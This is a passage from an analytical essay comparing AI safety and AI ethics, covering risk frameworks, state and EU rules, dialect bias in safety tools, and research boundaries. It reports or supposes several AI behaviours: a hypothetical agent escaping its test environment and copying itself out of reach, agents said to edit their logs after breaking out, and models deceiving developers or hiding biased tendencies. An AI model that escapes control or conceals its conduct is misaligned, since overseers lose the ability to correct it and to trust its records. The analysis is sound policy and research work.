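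Silva and Oduro, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that AI companies' risk frameworks converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for discrimination, so a model could rate Black applicants lower in every test without the framework requiring its developer to act. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves, without public consultation. Silva and Oduro argue that the choice of risks also affects research, because developers build tests for the risks in their frameworks and those tests then shape what other people study.

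Nvidia and Cohere took a different approach by including discrimination in their risk frameworks. Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and a model that raises this concern must go to an independent AI ethics committee for review. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. These examples show that developers can address discrimination in the same kind of document they use for weapons risks, but not how well this works. Judging that would require evidence that a committee had delayed or changed a model.

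The lists also change, and not always in the same direction. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. Three months later the European Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and in September Google DeepMind added it to its framework.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and many governments supported, covers more risks than the frameworks it compares, including scams and fake images, political influence, unreliable systems, lost jobs and the weakening of people's ability to make their own decisions. It could include more because it obliges nobody to act. Even so, it concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of AI and drops the 2025 edition's separate section on bias.

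### A hiring model and an escaped agent

Two hypothetical cases show how these texts work in practice. In the first, thousands of employers rank job applications with a large general-purpose model that consistently places Black applicants below equally qualified white ones. In the second, an AI agent built on a similar model escapes its test environment and copies itself to a rented server. Its operator can't shut it down there, but it hasn't hurt anybody yet.

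| Text | Hiring model | Escaped agent | Duty on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's remit, 2025 | Outside its focus | Covered | None; the institute does research and tests models |
| CAISI's remit, 2025 | Not named | Not named, but could count as a security risk | None; testing is voluntary |
| White House accord, 2026 | Not named | Covered if it enters systems in unintended ways | Controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary |
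| SB 53 | Excluded | Covered if it could cause harm above the thresholds | Publish and follow a framework; report certain incidents |
| RAISE Act | Excluded, on a definition close to California's | Covered on similar conditions | Similar, from January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered if the company judges the risk systemic | Always covered | Test, set limits and add safeguards; report serious incidents |
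| Company frameworks | Usually absent; Nvidia and Cohere include it | Usually covered | Whatever the company has promised |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No separate section | Discussed | None |

Suppose the hiring model costs a million people $2,000 each in wages, a total of $2 billion. It would still not meet SB 53's conditions, even if the threshold were lowered to one dollar. Lost wages are probably not damage to property, the losses come from a million separate decisions, and unfair ranking is not one of the behaviours the law lists.

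The law covers the escaped agent better, but less fully than its reputation suggests. Evading control is on its list of risks, so a large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses that danger. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. But an actual loss of control is reportable only in some cases. One is when it causes death or bodily injury. The other is when the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped because nothing blocked it, and harmed no one, would not qualify. The agents in Mustafa Suleyman's account, which edited their logs after breaking out, come closer, but somebody would still have to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had increased.

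European rules are stricter in both cases. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's systems. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can also count as a serious incident, which the company has 15 days to report. So a company that had decided discrimination was not a systemic risk might still have to report the hiring model once it learned that the model had helped employers break the law.

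### Why the lists are short

OpenAI gave the fullest public account of how a company chooses which risks to track. Under its April 2025 framework, the company would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

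The harm from the hiring model can be measured. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 contain a numerical test, which compares the proportions of each group that an employer selects. If software passes 30 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7, and anything below 0.8 normally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Nobody has an equally settled measure of how close an agent is to escaping human control. The hiring model fails OpenAI's other criteria, because employers discriminated long before AI, courts can order compensation, and the harm falls short of the required size. Those are reasons to cover discrimination in a different policy, but they would not justify having no policy for it.

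Legal certainty is a stronger reason for precise definitions in a statute than in a company's own policy. A developer facing a fine should be able to tell whether the law applies, and SB 53 directs officials who review its definitions to prefer simple ones that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training begins. Revenue and computing power meet that standard well, but the definition of catastrophic risk does not, because no one can calculate whether a new model will contribute to 49 deaths or 51. The death threshold makes the boundary look more exact than it is, though companies can infer from it roughly how large a disaster legislators had in mind.

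The remaining argument is that other laws deal with discrimination. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer protection, so the RAISE Act fills a gap. California's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, and New York City requires independent bias audits of some hiring software. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for recruitment systems, although the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

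Murder, theft and hacking are also illegal, and SB 53 takes its list of behaviours partly from the criminal law. Its drafters could fairly reply that punishment after 50 deaths comes too late, whereas a rejected job applicant can still sue. But few applicants ever learn why software rejected them. Most laws protecting applicants also put the duty on the employer, who did not train the model and may be unable to inspect it. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to sue the software company Workday as an agent of the employers using its tools, which extends responsibility beyond the employer towards the developer.

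The protection the other laws give also depends on enforcement. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it. Most discrimination by hiring models would fall into this category. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases, but the federal government was reducing its enforcement in the same months that it removed fairness from its AI institute's vocabulary.

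## What the divisions cost and what they protect

Most AI companies' risk frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, yet researchers have been measuring it for years, so leaving a risk out of a framework doesn't always stop research on it. To show that a boundary does harm, one has to find research that was needed and feasible, and show that the boundary is why nobody did it.

### Undone science

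Sociologists call such gaps undone science. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) give the example of a dispute over chlorine around the Great Lakes. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and a US–Canadian advisory commission argued that industry should give up most uses of chlorine because so many chlorine compounds had turned out to be poisonous. Manufacturers and federal officials insisted on judging each compound separately. The campaigners complained that nobody was systematically identifying the dangerous compounds among tens of thousands or more, or developing replacements.

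Money could have paid for the replacements but not for a complete search, because there were too many compounds, interacting in too many ways, for anyone to test them all. Frickel and colleagues call such research "undoable" and add that asking for more of it helped the regulators by implying that testing one compound at a time would eventually work.

People also disagree about which research gaps matter. Scientists may see research that campaigners consider neglected as "negative knowledge", meaning knowledge that is dangerous or not worth having. Campaigners can also disagree among themselves. In Britain, a minority of breast cancer activists wanted more research on environmental causes, while others trusted scientists to set the priorities. Calling a subject undone science is therefore also boundary work, and the claim needs evidence.

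### Safety tools that fail speakers of some dialects

Several tools meant to stop language models from producing abuse have worked badly for speakers of African American English. This is the best AI example of a problem that falls between two communities, but researchers mostly publish on it as a question of fairness.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of reducing toxicity in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and all four worked. One retrained the model on harmless comments, two steered it away from toxic wording as it wrote, and the last had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

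The team then checked what else had changed, using harmless tweets in African American English and versions of them in the English more typical of white Americans. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. If a model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that gives every word a one-in-fifty chance has a perplexity of 50. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on the others. One of the steering methods, at a strong setting, raised that ratio to nearly 400. People who compared the models' continuations of 100 half-tweets also found that the steered models strayed from the topic more when the opening was in African American English.

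Xu and colleagues traced this to the training data. All four methods depended on comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. Labellers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities. A model trained on such labels learns to avoid the dialect and the names of minority groups as well as the insults. GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so a ratio of 400 is unlikely today, but using a better model doesn't correct bad labels.

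Developers commonly train language models to score well with a reward model, which rates answers by how likely people are to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and then on the same material converted into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in the dialect, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model's results included what AI safety researchers would recognise as a safety failure. It scored a refusal higher when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave the PIN away higher when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

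Clumsy translation may explain some of the result. When Mire and colleagues compared the models' scores for matching texts in the two varieties, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher on the converted texts. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, only six did, and nine scored the dialect significantly higher. The texts written by people came without prompts, which may have made the scores less reliable. The PIN example is real, but it is uncertain how often such things happen to actual speakers.

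Training can also remove the visible part of a problem and leave the rest. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, showed 12 models texts in African American English or standard English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writers. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke it. When the question was openly about African Americans, however, the models trained on human feedback gave only positive descriptions. Safety researchers have long worried that training might suppress the signs of a bad tendency without removing the tendency. Hofmann and colleagues measured a case of this, though most people would classify their work as ethics.

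Audits need to measure wrongful blocking and missed abuse together. A filter that flags nothing in a particular language never wrongly blocks its speakers, so it would look perfectly fair to them in an audit that counts only wrongful blocks. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful messages and similar-looking harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. One system made both kinds of error most often in the same language.

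Sabadin and colleagues also describe a test that nobody seems to have built. It would pair harmful and innocent uses of the same message. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" may come from a stranger grooming a child, or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset of such pairs, in any language, for grooming, coercion or scams. This looks like undone science in the full sense, because people could make the pairs and the results would matter. It is less clear that the boundary caused this gap, since real examples would come from children's private conversations, which researchers can't simply publish.

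There is strong evidence that the dialect problem as a whole causes harm, but the evidence that the boundary is to blame is mixed. Researchers have studied the problem since 2019. Xu and colleagues published at a leading language conference whose papers anyone in AI safety could read, and some people outside the usual circle of fairness researchers clearly noticed such findings. In a 2021 survey of language-model risks that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, Laura Weidinger and others warned that methods for reducing toxic speech could disadvantage marginalised groups.

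But few people seem to have made it part of ordinary safety testing. Silva and Oduro found 91 safety papers whose main topic was evaluating harm and trustworthiness, a category that explicitly included biased outputs. None of the 91 abstracts made race a substantial subject. The repair can be simple. When Kim and colleagues retrained a filter that screens text prompts for image generators, most of the improvement came from showing it each dialect equally often. A more elaborate method, which concentrates on whichever group has the most errors, added little.

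### Duplicated work

Ethics research on transparency and safety research on interpretability both deal with opaque models. Roytburg and Miller point to a second area where the two fields may be duplicating work. Ethics researchers ask who is accountable for a system, while safety researchers ask how people can supervise one that is too complex to check directly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers also use some of the same tools. Both use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a model's answer, and autoencoders, which are networks that learn a compact description of data. Ethics researchers have used autoencoders to find bias in what a model has learned, and safety researchers have used them to find concepts that people can interpret.

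Projects can share a tool without duplicating work, though. Someone refused a loan needs to know what to change before applying again. A map of the network's internal parts wouldn't help that person, but it may be what a developer needs to find out why a model lies. To show duplication, someone would have to find pairs of projects that solved the same problem without knowing about each other, and nobody has counted those. Language specialists complain that newcomers to AI safety keep rediscovering their methods, which is some evidence of duplication, but it concerns a different boundary between fields. Rediscovery also has some value as an independent check.

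The two fields may also be wasting effort on evaluation. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not". These are versions of the same problem, and researchers who had seen one would probably have suspected the other sooner.

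### Claims that outsiders don't check

When experts avoid a subject, mistakes about it can persist. Grey goo remained the popular idea of nanotechnology's dangers for more than a decade after designers had begun to abandon small replicators. Most scientists who dismissed it had not analysed the later designs, so they could not tell the public which worry had become obsolete. Novels and newspapers also kept the idea popular, and might have done so whatever the scientists said.

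AI safety may have a similar weakness. Transformer describes a 2025 paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts to teach language to apes about fifty years earlier. The ape researchers read too much into what they saw. The paper warns that AI researchers could make the same mistake, because they are a small, close-knit group whose papers share authors and who already expect dangerous behaviour. The paper still takes scheming seriously and calls for better experiments.

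That warning gives a reason to suspect bias but doesn't measure it. A direct test would be to give the same transcripts to safety researchers and competent outsiders, hide the source, and compare how often each group saw scheming. Because there are few safety researchers, the test is more important, but it is also harder to find enough participants.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the lack of engagement between AI safety and AI ethics also lets caricatures survive, such as the belief that all safety researchers care mainly about the far future or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do. They found that about 95 per cent of papers did not engage with the other field, but they did not measure what the researchers who wrote them believe. The public may also be missing from the conversation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blames AI safety's lack of popular support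 on years of talking mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers.

### Labels that fall out of favour, and lost time

A label that attracts funding in one year can lead to a researcher losing a grant in another. The National Science Foundation's 2025 grant cancellations are good evidence of this, though nobody knows how much AI research they ended.

The effect may reach beyond the cancelled grants. Frickel and colleagues discuss a study based on interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they considered off limits. Formal bans explained some of it, but more often a colleague had got into trouble and become a "cautionary tale", and others then avoided the subject without telling anyone. One scientist worked only with animals such as mice and fruit flies to avoid attracting animal rights activists. Alcoholism researchers avoided trials that would teach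 patients to drink moderately, because the idea offended believers in total abstinence.

None of these people worked on AI, and the interviewers chose them to show the range of such experiences, not how common they are. But the mechanism would work the same way in AI. A doctoral student who sees an adviser lose a grant on algorithmic bias can pick another thesis topic, and no list of cancellations will record that choice.

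Joining the fields would not necessarily protect them. In 2025 the US standards agency removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the same agreement. Keeping separate labels gives researchers some chance that one will survive a change of government, so that they are not all exposed at once. The damage came from politicians' power over funding, and the division between the fields may have made it worse or better.

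Delay is the hardest harm to establish, but the dialect case at least shows a known problem recurring. Researchers showed in 2019 that labelled data wrongly marked African American English as abusive. The same kind of bias turned up in detoxified models in 2021 and reward models in 2025. In 2026 Kim and colleagues reported that a text filter for image prompts flagged 44 per cent of harmless prompts in Chicano English, nearly three times the rate for standard American English. Seven years is a long time in AI for a known problem to persist. But good labels in many dialects are expensive, and companies may have had other priorities, so a united field might have taken just as long.

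For catastrophic risk, seven years also passed between the AAAI panel's reassuring report and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Researchers who had started in 2009 would have worked with systems very different from today's, so some of their theory might have carried over, but many of their experiments would not have.

### What boundaries protect

A boundary saves people from checking everything. Edinburgh's anatomists did not have to refute each new map of the skull before continuing their own work. AI safety researchers get a similar benefit from working with people they know. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen members for a new research team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant has to be vetted, while "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". Choosing acquaintances saves time, but it selects for familiarity as well as ability.

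Boundaries also let researchers specialise. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, 163 papers engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, while thousands did neither. The 163 were more likely than the rest to raise discrimination as a risk (42 to 50 per cent, depending on the group, against 35 per cent) but less likely to offer techniques for measuring or reducing unfairness (18 to 25 per cent, against 30 per cent). These differences could be due to chance, but they fit the common experience that people who write about two fields at once have less room to build anything in either. Kasirzadeh, who argues for a wider idea of safety, accepts that focus has value until it crowds out other approaches or damages public trust.

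Another benefit is independence, which in AI often means independence from companies. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. Colleagues then avoided projects they expected the company to block. This account concerns only one company, but it describes the same private self-censorship that the American university researchers reported. A university or non-profit that keeps its distance from developers can publish unflattering findings, though it may lose access to their best models.

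Autonomy isn't always good, since outsiders are sometimes right. Rules against experiments on unwilling people deliberately prevent some research. Pressure from animal rights groups frightened some scientists but also helped bring about a 1985 American law requiring institutions to have committees that review animal experiments.

Finally, a separate community can help an unpopular approach survive. Most AI researchers had given up on neural networks before a few stubborn groups made them work. If everyone had answered to the same reviewers, those groups might have run out of money. In comments on Transformer, some readers defended AI safety's insularity on similar grounds, and one argued that grant committees reward only predictable work. Another thought the complaint about insularity was out of date, because companies, government institutes, start-ups, charities and universities now pursue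 very different research programmes. These are only readers' opinions, though the second is easy to check against the list of institutions. But separation helps a rival approach only if somebody funds it, and Drexler's supporters had separation without enough funding.

### When a study is worth its price

The costs and benefits above have no common unit, but a simple calculation can help with a single decision. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a study costs $5 million, the figure a lobbyist mentioned for the nanotechnology review that Congress dropped. Let p be the chance that the study changes a decision, and L the loss that the new decision avoids. The study pays for itself if

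p × L > $5 million.

If the loss is $1 billion, p needs to be only a little above 0.5 per cent.

Almost any study of a large danger seems to pass this test, which is a reason to be suspicious of the test. Anyone can claim that a study has a one-in-two-hundred chance of changing somebody's mind. But if a study can't distinguish between the possible answers, its result gives nobody a reason to act differently, so the study has no value however large the danger is.

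For example, a regulator might see a 10 per cent chance that a new technology will cause a $1 billion loss. A $200 million precaution would prevent the loss, but the expected loss is only $100 million, so the regulator does nothing. Two research teams then offer to investigate.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarming result if the danger is real | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of an alarming result if it is not | 20% | 80% |
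| Regulator's estimate of the danger after an alarming result | 31% | 10% |
| Regulator's response | Takes the precaution | Still does nothing |
| Average value of the study | $28 million | Nothing |

Study A produces an alarming result 26 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), which is p. The danger is real in 31 per cent of those cases (8 out of 26), so the expected loss rises to about $308 million. Taking the precaution then saves an average of $108 million after subtracting its cost, which is L, and 26 per cent of that is $28 million. Study B is as likely to raise an alarm about a harmless technology as about a dangerous one, so any money spent on it would be wasted.

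An audit of a toxicity filter resembles Study A, because it can come out either way and the developer can retrain the filter if the result is bad. A poll on the probability of extinction is probably closer to Study B, since experts who cannot measure the danger would give similar answers whether or not it was real. The National Academies' review of molecular manufacturing fell between the two, since it found no obvious conflict with known science but could not predict how well a factory would work. The lobbyist who expected such a review to reveal nothing new was in effect treating it as a Study B.

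A study that passes the test may still not be the best use of the money, because another might do more for the same price. The calculation also leaves out the harm that waiting for results can cause. In the chlorine dispute, the campaigners thought that each new round of testing gave manufacturers more time to sell the compounds.

### Working on shared problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with problems that both fields already have. They don't ask the fields to merge or settle their philosophical differences, and they accept that ignoring or attacking the other side is sometimes appropriate. Evaluation is an obvious place to begin, because about three-quarters of the papers from each field, among the 163 they examined, dealt with whether safety claims rest on good enough evidence.

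They also suggest studying how safeguards interfere with one another, and who gets hurt when they do. Examples include the dialect studies and a mathematical result that training a model to be both private and resistant to attack is harder than achieving either alone. A third subject is the behaviour of many AI systems together, which could fail in the same way at the same time if developers build them from the same parts. Only six of the 163 papers discussed it.

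Among the papers that tried hardest to connect the fields, 13 of the 38 safety papers discussed public oversight, including outside audits with real authority, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. The difference is surprising because this is an interest the fields share, and ethics researchers practically invented the auditing of AI systems.

Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attacks and to treat groups equally. For a toxicity filter, that would mean publishing how often it wrongly blocks text and how often it misses abuse in each dialect. Keeping the two figures separate would be wise, because a combined score would let a developer offset failing one group by doing very well on something else. They also want safety researchers to share their interpretability tools with people who audit models for bias, and ethics researchers to show how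 to consult the people whose "human values" a model should follow.

### Agreement without shared values

People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this approach for AI, borrowing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement". One person may want independent audits to catch biased hiring software, and another to catch models that could help build weapons. They don't have to agree on which danger is worse. The distraction experiments are somewhat encouraging, since reading about extinction did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms.

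Such an agreement can easily break down once someone has to fill in the details. The White House accord of September 2026 gave both of these people the outside audits they wanted. But it names cyberattacks and weapons and does not mention discrimination, so the person worried about hiring software got audits with no commitment that they would cover that concern.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh seeks a deeper kind of agreement with an "accumulative" account of existential risk. Most AI extinction scenarios involve one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. In the accumulative account, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust build up and weaken society until some shock brings it down. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present it as a way to treat today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control as different degrees of people losing power over their lives.

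If that is right, work on present harms would also make catastrophe less likely, but nobody has estimated by how much. Without such estimates, people could call almost any social problem an existential risk, which wouldn't help funders choose between them. People who study discrimination may also object that it is wrong whether or not it leads to collapse. If their work is justified as a way to prevent collapse, it could lose support if the link turned out to be weak.

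### Co-option, dilution and false unity

Critics of cooperation usually fear that the stronger side will take what it finds useful. A company might add the word "fairness" to its safety policy and change nothing about how it tests models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention this danger themselves. It happened in nanotechnology, where supporters of the National Nanotechnology Initiative kept Drexler's term but rejected the machines he proposed.

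Another worry is dilution. A team responsible for every possible harm may examine none of them properly, and two groups that write a joint statement may leave out whatever either finds objectionable. The 2015 open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI avoided that disagreement by not specifying which pitfalls it meant. This vagueness was useful for collecting signatures but would be a defect in a law. Nobody has compared joint AI programmes with specialised ones over several years, so how often dilution happens is unknown.

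The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brings together researchers from AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller welcome the association but note that its call for papers tended to sort the two fields into separate tracks. They would like some sessions to require papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both sides.

Separate conference tracks help by putting specialised work in front of people who can judge it. But holding them in the same building can make the groups seem united while each attends its own talks. A researcher studying how a safety filter treats African American English would still have to choose which track to present in.
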